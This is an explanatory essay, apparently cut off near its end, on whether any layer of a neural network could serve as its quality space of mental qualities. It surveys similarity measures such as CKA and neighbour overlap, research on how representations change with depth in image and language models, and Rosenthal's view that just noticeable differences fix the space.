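# Which layer of a neural network, if any, holds its quality space

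## Quality spaces, layers and the problem of choosing between them

A quality space orders mental qualities by similarity. Mental qualities are the properties in which seeing red differs from seeing blue, or tasting salt from tasting sugar. More similar qualities lie closer together in the space, so red is nearer to orange than to blue. Quality spaces are useful because single qualities are hard to describe. Few people can say anything helpful about what red is like on its own, but anyone with ordinary colour vision can say which colours it is more like and less like, and those comparisons can be combined into a map. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, lists dozens of works in philosophy, neuroscience and psychology that now use such maps, under names including qualia space, phenomenal space and perceptual space.

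Artificial neural networks contain something that looks like a map of this kind. A deep network processes its input in many successive layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. The more similar the numbers that two pictures produce at a layer, the closer together the pictures are there. If a network had mental qualities, these distances would be a natural place to look for its quality space. But the distances change from layer to layer, sometimes so much that a picture's closest neighbour at one layer is not its closest neighbour at another. Anyone looking for the quality space therefore has to explain which layer counts, why several do, or why none does.

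One can ask which of a network's structures would be its quality space if a given theory applied, without deciding whether any network is conscious. Most of the theories are about people and brains, and applying them to networks is usually an extension that needs separate justification.

### Two ways to build a quality space

Colour is the standard example of a quality space, and Paßler and Doerig (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*. Experimenters show people a reference colour, say blue, and ask whether purple or orange looks more like it. After many such comparisons, an algorithm called multidimensional scaling places the colours as points in a space, so that the more alike two colours look to people, the closer together they are. Hues form a ring in this space, whereas wavelengths of light lie along a line from violet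 to red, so the ring is not simply a copy of the physics. With brightness and saturation (how vivid a colour looks) included, the space has three dimensions.

The quality spaces of other senses have different shapes. Pitch forms a helix, because notes an octave apart sound alike even though one is higher. For smell, the psychologist Hans Henning proposed a prism in 1916, with six primary odours at its corners. He chose the six partly from impressions that he and two collaborators had gathered on a walk through a botanical garden. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions the space of odours has.

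Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, mention several ways to collect similarity judgments: direct ratings, picking the odd one out of three, and arranging items so that similar ones sit together. In all of these, people judge, more or less explicitly, how alike two things are.

The other way of building a quality space starts from the just noticeable difference, or JND. *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (Rosenthal, 2025) defines two stimuli as just noticeably different for a person at a time if the person can tell that they differ, but would take them for the same if they were physically any closer. Experimenters count a person as able to tell two stimuli apart when the person signals a difference on some fixed share of trials, sometimes 50%, sometimes more.

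To build a colour space from JNDs, an experimenter starts with any colour and finds its immediate neighbours by making the smallest physical changes that the subject can detect. The experimenter then finds the neighbours of those colours, and continues outward until a further change produces something the subject cannot perceive at all, which marks an edge of the space. The fewer JNDs between two colours, the more similar they are. If, to use invented figures, 30 JNDs separated red from orange and 200 separated red from blue, red would be more like orange than blue. Rosenthal prefers this method because introspective judgments of similarity are less reliable than perceptual discrimination.

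Rosenthal admits that the procedure gives irregular results. People differ in what they can discriminate, and the same person differs from one occasion to another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that just noticeable difference can also be asymmetric, so that one sample is just noticeably different from a second but the second is not just noticeably different from the first. Rosenthal treats these irregularities as the ordinary noise of fine measurement.

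Discrimination thresholds and similarity judgments don't always give the same quality space. Victor and Conte, in *High-dimensional structure of a perceptual space of visual textures*, used artificial textures whose contrast, edges and corners can be controlled separately. People's discrimination thresholds gave a roughly Euclidean space with an axis for each low-level feature. Their similarity judgments, for textures that differed by more than a threshold amount, gave a warped version of that space, with bent axes and different angles between them. Victor and Conte (2025), in *Task-dependent modulation of similarity judgments*, add that the geometry of a perceptual space can change with the task, for example between discriminating things and grouping them. Anyone looking for a network's quality space therefore has to say which kind of human measurement it should match.

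### Layers, activations and output scores

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which holds a number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The input units hold the stimulus, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output units hold the answer. The units in between form the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right.

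A layer's activation is the list of numbers that its units hold for a given input. Just as a list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, a list of a thousand numbers gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The Euclidean distance between two such points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. A layer's similarity structure is the pattern of distances between its activations for a set of stimuli.

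Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, arrange their layers in a particular way. Instead of replacing the list of numbers, each stage (a "block") computes a correction and adds it on:

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the list that arrives at block l, and f_l(x_l) is what the block computes from it. The running list is called the residual stream. What one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, which is one reason neighbouring layers of a transformer often resemble each other.

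After the last block, a linear map turns the stream into output scores, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. A language model has one score for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and an image classifier has one for every label it can give. The final layer is the last activation before this map, so it does not include the scores.

### Comparing one similarity structure with another

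To compare layers, researchers write each similarity structure as a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. Each cell holds the distance between its row's stimulus and its column's. The diagonal is all zeros and the two halves mirror each other, so m stimuli give m(m − 1)/2 distinct numbers. People's similarity judgments go into a table of the same form.

The table keeps the distances between stimuli and drops the axes of the space. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, introduced their version of the method to answer an objection by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. Fodor and Lepore asked what it could mean to say that two networks represent something in the same way if they have different numbers of units, and so spaces with different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions need not match, as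 long as the same pairs of stimuli are close together, and the same pairs far apart, in both spaces. They measured the agreement by correlating the two lists of distances. This correlation stays the same if either space is shifted, rotated, reflected or stretched evenly in all directions. The method works just as well for two layers of one network, or for a layer and a person.

A common choice is rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank in its table, counting from the smallest, and then correlates the two sets of ranks. Tied distances share the average of the ranks they cover. A result of 1 means that both tables put the pairs in the same order, −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that the orders have no consistent relation. Ranks suit human ratings because there is seldom reason to think that a rated difference of 6 is exactly twice a rated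 difference of 3.

### Four pictures and three layers

A toy network shows how layers can disagree. It receives four pictures, which vary in colour c (0 for red, 1 for green) and in kind k (0 for an apple, 1 for a ball). Its three layers hold two numbers each:

- first layer: (3c, k)
- second layer: (2c, 2k)
- third layer: (c, 3k)

The output depends only on k, so the red apple and the green apple get the same score. The layers fit the residual form above, since each block adds (−c, k) to its input. The first layer's (3c, k) becomes (2c, 2k) at the second layer and (c, 3k) at the third, which is the final layer.

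The four pictures make six pairs, two of each type, with these distances:

| The two pictures differ in | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| colour only | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 3.16 | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The red apple's nearest neighbour is the red ball at the first layer. At the second layer, the red ball and the green apple are equally near, and at the third the green apple is nearest.

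Anyone who has the two numbers from any one layer can recover both c and k exactly by division. A researcher who tested each layer for colour information would find all of it in every layer, including the last, even though the output doesn't use it. Testing what information a layer carries will therefore not settle which layer is the quality space, because the layers differ only in how much each property counts towards distance.

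Rank correlation measures how closely the layers agree, and between the first and third layers it is 0.5. At the first layer, the kind-only pairs share rank 1.5, the colour-only pairs share 3.5 and the pairs that differ in both share 5.5. At the third layer, the kind-only and colour-only pairs swap ranks. The average rank is 3.5, so the deviations from it, in the same order, are −2, 0 and 2 at the first layer and 0, −2 and 2 at the third. Multiplying the two layers' deviations for each of the six pairs and adding the products gives 8 out of a possible 16, which is the correlation of 0.5. The second layer has a correlation of 0.87 with each of the other two.

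The rank correlation between the two layers is 0.5, even though no picture has the same nearest neighbour at both. It comes entirely from the pairs that differ in both respects, which are the farthest apart at either layer. Correlating the raw distances instead gives about −0.38, which would make the layers mildly opposed. A single correlation is therefore somewhat suspect until one knows which pairs produced it.

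Rescaling every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 would turn all three layers in the example into the same square and remove the disagreement between them. But rescaling is itself a decision about similarity. It makes colour and kind count equally at every layer, and the activations alone give no reason to prefer that to plain distance. Rescaling also would not generally remove the disagreement in a real network, because its layers can bend and fold the arrangement of stimuli as well as stretch it.

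### Why a theory of mental qualities has to choose

The idea that a mental quality is a place in a space of activations goes back at least to the philosopher Paul Churchland in the 1980s. In his simplest case, which Leitl (1997) transcribed in *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*, a taste sensation is a point in a four-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of the pathways from the sweet, sour, salty and bitter receptors. The similarity of two tastes is "the proximity of the relevant codings within gustatory state-space". With only ten distinguishable levels on each axis, the space holds 10,000 different tastes. Churchland treated colour the same way. According to McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, Churchland identified what it is like to see red with the pattern of neural activation that defines a location in the brain's colour state space.

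There was little question about which layer held the pattern in the artificial networks of the time, because the typical network of 1980 to 1995 had only one or two hidden layers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Laakso and Cottrell, for example, tested Churchland's idea by training small networks to sort measured colour samples under five names. In the main experiment each network had a single hidden layer of three units. That layer was the only candidate, since the input just recorded the light and the output just gave a name. In most of the input codes, samples of one colour lay scattered among samples of others. At the hidden units the colours fell into groups much like those that people make, though this is less surprising than it sounds, because the training labels were human colour names. Networks that had started from different random weights also agreed closely,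 with correlations above 0.87 between their tables of distances.

Deep networks have from five to several hundred hidden layers. According to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Churchland's later book *Plato's Camera* (2012) still describes what a network has learned in terms of high-dimensional maps in the activations of layers of neurons. A network with a hundred layers therefore has a hundred maps that could be its quality space.

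The choice of layer matters more the more closely a theory ties qualities to similarity. Rosenthal ties them very closely, holding that a mental quality is the quality it is because of its location relative to others. If a theorist applied that view to the toy network and read the locations off the activations, the red apple would produce one quality at the first layer, close to the red ball's, and another at the third, close to the green apple's. The theory would need a rule for choosing between them. Rosenthal's account of consciousness would need the same rule. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) holds that a state is conscious only when its subject is aware of being in it, and that this awareness represents the state by its relative location in its quality space. The awareness can be right or wrong about that location only if there is a definite space.

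Fleming and Shea separate two versions of the claim that similarity is part of experience. In the stronger version, the shape of the whole space affects what every experience is like, so a creature that could only ever see one flash of light would not see it as having any particular colour. A different layer would then mean a different experience at every point, even for a picture the network received alone. In the weaker version, subjects experience similarity only between things they are actually experiencing. The choice of layer would then matter when the apple and the balls appear together, and much less when the apple appears alone.

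Someone can also reject both versions and treat similarity merely as evidence of where in a system the qualities arise. Neuroscientists reason this way when they favour the brain's visual area V4 over V1 as a basis of colour experience. On this view, choosing the wrong layer would be a mistake about where the qualities arise, and would leave open what they are.

The main answers to the question are these:

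- What the whole system can discriminate fixes the quality space, and no layer has a special claim to it.
- The right layer is the one whose dissimilarity matrix best matches similarity judgments.
- The right layer lies somewhere in the middle of the network, between the raw input and the demands of the output.
- The right layer is the one whose similarities later processing uses, or a higher-order state (a state that represents or monitors another state of the same system); Paßler and Doerig defend the first of these for brains, against the search for the best match.
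- The final layer has the best claim, because the output scores depend on the input only through it.
- Several layers make up the quality space together, or else each has its own similarity structure and none is privileged.

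## How similarity structure changes from the first layer to the last

Each answer on that list has to fit how a network's similarity structure changes with depth. In most networks that researchers have measured, the early layers group stimuli that share surface features, such as the background colour of a photograph or the wording of a sentence. Later layers group stimuli of the same kind or with the same meaning. Near the last layer, the structure often shifts again to suit the output the network has to produce. All of these patterns have exceptions, and how abrupt the changes look depends partly on the measure.

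### Two ways to track the change

A common way to compare whole layers is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended for neural networks. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same kind of table for another layer and the same stimuli. Then

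CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one layer rise and fall together with units in the other. Comparing stimuli instead of units gives the same number. If each layer has a table of the similarities between every pair of stimuli, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. A result of 1 means the tables are proportional, and 0 means no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

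Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the same layer of another. The matching layer came out as most similar 99.3% of the time under CKA, but only 45.4% of the time under linear regression, the best rival measure. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it mainly reflects the broad arrangement of the stimuli.

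Neighbour overlap looks at the fine arrangement instead. For each stimulus, one lists its k nearest neighbours at layer l and at layer m, and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap(l, m) = average over all stimuli i of |S_l(i) ∩ S_m(i)| / k

where S_l(i) is the set of the k stimuli nearest to stimulus i at layer l. An overlap of 0.5 means that, on average, half of the neighbours are the same.

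In the toy network of apples and balls, CKA between the first and third layers is 18/82, or about 0.22, and CKA between the second layer and either of the others is 0.78. A neighbour overlap figure means little without k, the number of nearest neighbours listed for each picture. Overlap between the first and third layers is 0 when k is 1 and 1 when k is 2. The picture that differs in both colour and kind is the farthest at every layer, so the two nearest neighbours are always the same two pictures.

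Several recent studies use information imbalance, a measure related to neighbour overlap. For each stimulus, it finds the nearest neighbour at one layer and that neighbour's rank at a second layer. The average rank, multiplied by two and divided by the number of stimuli, is close to 0 if nearest neighbours stay near and about 1 if the second layer's ranks are unrelated to the first's. Unlike CKA and neighbour overlap, information imbalance can change when the two layers are swapped.

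### Image networks

The classic study of neighbours across depth is *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020). It tracks 90,000 photographs from 300 categories through ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, by listing each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours. At the input, the photographs form two large clusters, roughly the light ones and the dark ones. By layer 34 these clusters have disappeared, and a few very simple pictures, such as dots on a plain background, appear on a large share of the neighbour lists, the most common on 75,663 of them. Two photographs can therefore be neighbours at that depth without having much in common.

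At layer 97 there are again two clusters, but now one holds mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts. These two clusters still contain 97% of the photographs at layer 142, but then they break up quickly. Layer 145 has separate clusters for dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles, and the output has roughly one cluster per category.

The neighbour lists change unevenly. Between layers 10 and 142, replacing half of a photograph's neighbours takes 20 to 30 layers, but layer 142 alone replaces nearly half. The share of neighbours that come from the photograph's own category rises from 10% to 72% in the last ten or so layers. Doimo and colleagues compared this to nucleation, in which crystals suddenly form in a liquid.

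When Doimo and colleagues measured the same network with linear CKA, they found a much smoother change, with each layer's similarity to the output rising steadily from the early layers on. They suggest that CKA picks up broad divisions, like the one between animals and artefacts, which form early and which the network later needs to tell the categories apart. Neighbour lists change only when the closest photographs do. If that is right, the two results are compatible, because the broad arrangement approaches its final form gradually while the fine arrangement reaches it suddenly. The sudden change also depends on the stimuli. ResNet152 showed it clearly on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, but not on handwritten digits or on a simpler set of pictures with ten categories.

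More recent work shows that neither the pace nor the direction of change is the same in every image network. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared four large ones:

- ViT, a transformer that classifies images
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier (it builds each feature from small patches of the layer below)
- DINOv2, a transformer that learns without labels, by matching a second network's response to altered versions of the same image
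- iGPT, a transformer that predicts the next pixel

Mahaut and Baroni first tested for surface similarity. They sorted images by number of edges, warmth of colour and roughness of texture. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these categories with it, against 15.2% by chance. For example, the neighbours of a picture of a sporting dog in these layers were mostly pictures with green backgrounds. In the middle layers they were four-legged mammals, often in the same pose, and in the late layers of every network but iGPT they were dogs, often of the same breed.

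Only the two classifiers lost much of the surface similarity between the first layer and the last. In DINOv2's late layers, neighbours were similar in both surface and meaning. In iGPT, surface similarity rose slightly, to 51% in the middle layers, and neighbours never had much in common judged by human labels. So "surface first, meaning later" describes what layers gain with depth fairly well, but some networks lose hardly any surface structure.

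In ViT and DINOv2 the neighbours changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no jump like ResNet152's. Mahaut and Baroni measured this with information imbalance, which is less sensitive to small changes in rank than the overlap between short lists of neighbours. If every nearest neighbour among 10,000 images fell from first to fortieth, the imbalance would rise by only 0.008, though all of those neighbours would drop off lists of 30. Even by this measure, ConvNeXt changed erratically. Its imbalance with its own middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. A network's similarity structure can thus become less like that of a later layer before becoming more like it.

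Most of the change can also come early. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied iGPT and ESM-2, a family of transformers that fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, each layer replaced about half of a protein's neighbours. In the middle of the larger models, successive layers shared over 90% of neighbours, before the neighbours changed again in the last layers. iGPT showed a similar but milder pattern, with successive layers sharing about 70% of neighbours early on and 90% after that.

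### Language models

In language models, a passage's nearest neighbours also change after the first layer. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran passages of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) through five language models with 32 layers each. In four of the models, from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20, a passage's nearest neighbours were no longer the ones it had at the first layer. In the fifth, OPT, the same was true from about layer 17 to layer 23.

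Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's activations to find out what replaced the input's structure. Sentence length became much harder to recover as the phase began. Scores on tests of grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, were at or near their best during the phase. Sentence length also seems to shape neighbourhoods. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) ranks the number of tokens among the five leading features of the local geometry in an early layer of the Pythia model, whatever the neighbourhood size.

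Translations give a more direct test of meaning, because a sentence and its translation share little else. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, ran English sentences from novels and their translations into six languages through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. If two English sentences are neighbours because of what they mean, their Italian translations should be neighbours too. The match was best in the central layers for all six languages. It was better at the last layer than at the first.

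Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, showed the same shift using prompts about the atomic numbers of 50 chemical elements, with 11 wordings for each element. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with the same wording clustered together, whichever element they named. At layer 50, all 11 prompts about magnesium clustered together, and related elements lay near each other. These results are two-dimensional plots made with a method that can distort larger distances, so they are better evidence about which prompts are close together than about the overall arrangement.

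Researchers disagree about how sharp the boundaries are. Cheng and colleagues describe a phase transition, but in four of their models the new phase takes up more than a third of the network. *CAST* (2025) divides language models into early, middle and late groups of layers, with clear drops in CKA between the groups. Lei and Cooper traced how the probability of the eventual answer built up through Llama 3 8B and saw no hard boundaries. According to *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), the layers where CKA changes most are much the same for one model across different datasets, but differ between models. So change probably does speed up at certain layers, but which layers those are depends on the model.

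The choice of measure matters here too. Cheng and colleagues got clear results with information imbalance and broadly similar ones with CKA, but they could not interpret their results with neighbour overlap or the correlation of distance tables.

### The turn towards the output

Cheng and colleagues found that information about which words a passage contained fell sharply after a language model's first few layers, then rose again after the middle phase. They think the model encodes concrete words again as it prepares to output the next word.

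Lei and Cooper used two kinds of prompt to separate a fact from the next word. After "Mg's atomic number is", the next word is the fact itself. After a question about the atomic number, the next word is usually just "The". They measured how well a linear formula could recover an element's group, its column in the periodic table, from the activations. In the late layers, recovery was clearly worse for questions about the group than for unfinished sentences about it, and the gap widened with depth. This suggests that late layers are geared towards producing the very next word, though the evidence concerns what information the layers hold rather than distances.

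How similarity structure changes in the last layers depends on what the network is trained to output. Acevedo and colleagues compared pairs of photographs from the same category and measured how well the neighbours of one photograph predicted those of the other, using an imbalance score that is lower when the prediction is better. In iGPT the imbalance fell to about 0.65 at 42% of the depth and then rose to about 0.85 at the last layer, presumably because predicting a pixel depends more on nearby colours than on what the picture shows. In DINOv2 it kept falling until the last layer, where it reached about 0.35. DINOv2 is trained to make its final layer useful for many tasks, so its last layers don't have to shift towards more superficial features. In a classifier like ResNet152, the output is a category, so the shift towards the output is also what groups images by category.

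### Where in a block to measure

In a transformer, "the activation at layer 20" is ambiguous. Each block first applies attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The phrase could refer to the attention output, the feed-forward output, the residual stream after either one, or an intermediate step within either one. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, sampled 11 places in every layer. In a model with 32 layers, that gives 352 similarity structures for each choice of token.

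The toy network shows that the result can depend on whether we measure similarity in the stream or in what the blocks add to it. Both blocks add (−c, k), so the similarity structure of what they add is the same at both stages, with the red apple equally near to the red ball and the green apple. In the stream, the red apple's nearest neighbour changes from the red ball to the green apple.

Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNet-62, an image network that, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a running total. The results formed a grid pattern. Activations taken just after an addition resembled each other, even several blocks apart, but activations from inside the blocks did not resemble each other in this way. A researcher would therefore report gradual change after sampling only the running total, but much more variety after sampling only the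 insides of blocks.

### The growing length of the residual stream

The length of an activation is its distance from zero. When a block adds f to a stream x, the squared length becomes

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖f‖² + 2x·f

The last term is negative only if f points against x, so the stream gets longer unless the blocks' outputs systematically point against it, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case. If every block adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the x·f terms average to zero, and the expected squared length after L blocks is L. After 64 blocks the stream is therefore about 8 units long, compared with 64 if all the additions pointed the same way.

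Growth is typical of "pre-norm" transformers, which standardise the length of the stream only on its way into each block. "Post-norm" designs standardise the stream itself after each addition, which controls its scale but makes training less stable, according to *SiameseNorm* (2026). *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several proposed ways to contain the growth in pre-norm models.

Scaling every stimulus's vector by the same factor would change neither neighbour lists nor CKA. But when the stream's vectors are long, each layer's addition is small relative to them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the length of what each layer adds with the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. Between those points, the stream's similarity structure will tend to look almost unchanged from layer to layer,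 even if the layers' own outputs differ greatly from one another.

Vectors for different stimuli can also grow by different amounts, so distances and angles can give different similarity structures. Suppose three stimuli have the stream vectors (2, 0), (6, 0) and (2, 2). The first is closer to the third (distance 2) than to the second (distance 4), but it has the same direction as the second. In a pre-norm transformer, angles better reflect what the next block receives. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a single coordinate can become very large without much changing what that block computes. Such a coordinate could still dominate the distances.

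The vectors in a transformer tend to lie in a narrow cone, so the angle between almost any two is small. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by subtracting the average vector of their 5,000 nouns before comparing angles. That removes the shared direction, but it also makes the measured similarity of two words depend on which other words are in the set.

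### Which token position

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token at every layer, so to represent a sentence as one point in a space, a researcher has to pick a token or combine several. Cheng and colleagues used the last token, because in these models each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last can reflect the whole passage. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens. They concluded that meaning emerges after the number of independent directions in the activations has peaked and fallen, while Cheng and colleagues placed it during the peak. Cheng and colleagues think the choice of token may be part of the reason for this disagreement.

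Acevedo and colleagues tested the choice directly with their English and Italian sentences. All the methods matched translations best in the central layers, but using many tokens gave a much better match than using only the last one. Averaging the tokens' vectors worked better than joining them end to end, probably because joining preserves word order, which differs between the languages. In the early layers, averaging more tokens improved the match, but joining more did not. So the choice of position affected both how strong the similarity was at a given layer and how it changed with depth.

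The differences between a sentence's tokens also vary with depth. In DeepSeek-V3's first layers, the neighbours of a sentence's last token give almost no information about the neighbours of the token five places before it. They give the most information between about 60% and 90% of the way through the network, so it matters less there which token a researcher picks.

A word has no fixed vector, because its activation depends on the text before it. Schiekiera and colleagues extracted a vector for each noun in four ways: averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, inside a question about the word's meaning, and inside the instructions for two different word-association tasks. When a word consisted of several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

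## The view that the whole system's discriminations fix the space

The similarity structure that a researcher finds inside a network depends on the layer, the place within a block and the token. Someone who defines the quality space by what the whole system can tell apart can ignore all three. Rosenthal has developed such a view for people and other animals, and it extends to networks fairly naturally with a few adjustments.

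### Why discrimination comes first

Rosenthal starts from the premise that the role of mental qualities is to let a creature tell stimuli apart. We describe the quality of seeing red as the one that lets us pick out red things. If two stimuli produced exactly the same quality, we could not tell them apart by looking. So a complete map of the stimuli that someone can discriminate is also a map of that person's mental qualities.

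Rosenthal holds that the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) between stimuli is the only measure of how similar two qualities are. On this view, a quality's position in the space depends on the qualities that are barely distinguishable from it. The similarity of distant qualities, such as red and blue, follows from the chain of small steps between them.

The philosopher Holger Lyre objects that discriminations only compare stimuli in pairs and so can't order experiences. Rosenthal replies that an experience appears to us the way it does when we perceive some type of stimulus, so an ordering of the stimuli is also an ordering of the appearances.

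People's reports of how similar their experiences are are harder to check than their ability to tell stimuli apart. Experimenters control which stimulus a person gets, but they have no independent check on which quality it produces. Introspection also seems less accurate. In experiments that Rosenthal cites, people were slower and less accurate at matching how colours appeared to them than at matching the colours of objects. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, people judged two neighbouring colour patches to be the same, but when they adjusted a disk to match them, their settings roughly followed the differences in wavelength.

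Rosenthal admits that finding every JND one at a time would take far too long, so multidimensional scaling is a useful shortcut. But for Rosenthal, scaling only approximates the quality space, which the JNDs determine.

### Clark's alternative

The philosopher Austen Clark builds the space from similarities among the qualities themselves. According to Rosenthal, Clark objects to counting just-noticeable differences because they vary in size, so equal counts need not mean equal differences. Rosenthal accepts that they vary but thinks every other measure of similarity varies more.

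Clark also offers a way to measure similarity without introspection, taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose we condition an animal to respond to one stimulus. If the response spreads to a second stimulus but not to a third, the first is more similar to the second than to the third. Rosenthal objects that the results would depend on which response we conditioned, and that the test would leave many stimuli uncompared. That leaves introspective judgments, which are clear enough when we compare orange with red and green, but much less clear when we ask whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

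In Victor and Conte's texture experiments, similarity judgments gave a warped version of the threshold-based space, which poses a difficulty for Rosenthal. He could say that the judgments are inaccurate, but if the warping is systematic, Clark could reasonably answer that similarity across large distances is more than a sum of small steps.

### Counting JNDs in a network

Rosenthal's papers are about people and other animals, so applying the view to a network extends it. The extension assumes that a network's answers can serve the same purpose as a person's reports or an animal's trained responses. The experimenter then tests the system from outside and doesn't need to choose a layer.

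Suppose we show two colour patches to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask whether they are the same or different. Half of the pairs are identical, so a model that always answered "same" would be right 50% of the time. We call two hues just noticeably different if the difference between them is the smallest at which the model is right 75% of the time. Starting from red, we find the first hue that is just noticeably different, use it as the new reference, and repeat until we reach yellow. The number of steps is the distance from red to yellow.

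Let g be the output score for "different" minus the score for "same". If the model samples its answer in the usual way,

P("different") = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Here T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, and at temperature 0 the model always gives the answer with the higher score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that g = d − 2 for hues between red and yellow, where d is the difference in degrees on a standard hue circle. At T = 1, the model correctly answers "same" for identical patches 88% of the time and "different" for patches 2.5° apart 62% of the time. The average is 75%, so the JND is 2.5°. Red and yellow are 60° apart, which is 24 JNDs.

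Suppose the model is half as sensitive between yellow and green, which are also 60° apart, so that g = d/2 − 2. The JND there is 5°, and green is 12 JNDs from yellow. Yellow is therefore more similar to green than to red for this model, although the angles are equal. A full colour space would also include brightness and saturation, and a route through paler colours might take fewer steps. It's natural to count steps along the shortest route.

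Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, used much the same procedure with 20 models. They had each model compare a picture with increasingly distorted versions until it reported a difference, then made that version the new reference. Because the answers were unstable, they accepted a JND only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels. On a 50-level scale of colour saturation, the first JND was at about level 4 for people, 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17 for InternVL2.5-78B. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are better evidence that the method works than of what current models can discriminate.

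### Why a network needs noise, sampling or a threshold

A deterministic network always gives the same answer to the same input, so its accuracy on any one pair of patches is either 0% or 100%, never 75%. In the example, at temperature 0, the answer switches from "same" to "different" as the gap between the hues passes 2°.

We could call that switching point a JND, but it exists only because the −2 in the formula sets a threshold for answering "different". Suppose we instead show two pairs, only one of which contains a difference, and ask which one it is. If the model just compares the two values of g, the −2 cancels out. At temperature 0 there is then no interesting JND to find, because the model picks the right pair however small the difference is, down to the smallest change that the picture file and the network's arithmetic can register.

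Where the randomness comes from sampling, the JNDs depend on the temperature:

| Temperature | JND, red to yellow | JNDs from red to yellow | JND, yellow to green | JNDs from yellow to green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2° | 30 | 4° | 15 |
| 1 | 2.5° | 24 | 5° | 12 |
| 2 | 4.4° | 13.6 | 8.8° | 6.8 |

The ratio between the two distances stays at 2 throughout because the model has the same bias against answering "different" in both regions. If g were d/2 − 1 between yellow and green, the two distances would be equal at temperature 0, but 24 and about 14 at temperature 1. The experimenter's choice of temperature can therefore change the shape of the space as well as its size.

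In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a different source of noise. They kept the relevant difference fixed, such as the difference in contrast between two patches, and varied irrelevant details like the exact positions of the shapes. In most of their perceptual tasks, the models' choices changed gradually with the strength of the evidence, much as people's do. Among equally difficult pictures, the gap between the output scores also predicted which answers were correct.

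They also found strong biases. By their fitted curve, Qwen 2.5 7B would judge the lower of two equal circles to be the larger only about 12.5% of the time. An experimenter who always put the larger circle at the bottom would badly underestimate what the model can discriminate.

The amount of irrelevant variation is also partly arbitrary, and adding more will generally make the JNDs larger. Human subjects' responses are noisy without the psychologist adding anything, but someone testing a network has to decide how much variation to add, and Rosenthal's account offers no rule for deciding.

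### When a layer merges two inputs

The tests ignore layers, but layers still limit what the tests can find. Let a_l(x) be the complete activation at layer l for input x, including every position. In a feed-forward network, each layer depends only on the one before it:

a_{l+1}(x) = f_{l+1}(a_l(x))

If inputs x and y give identical activations at layer l, then

a_{l+1}(x) = f_{l+1}(a_l(x)) = f_{l+1}(a_l(y)) = a_{l+1}(y)

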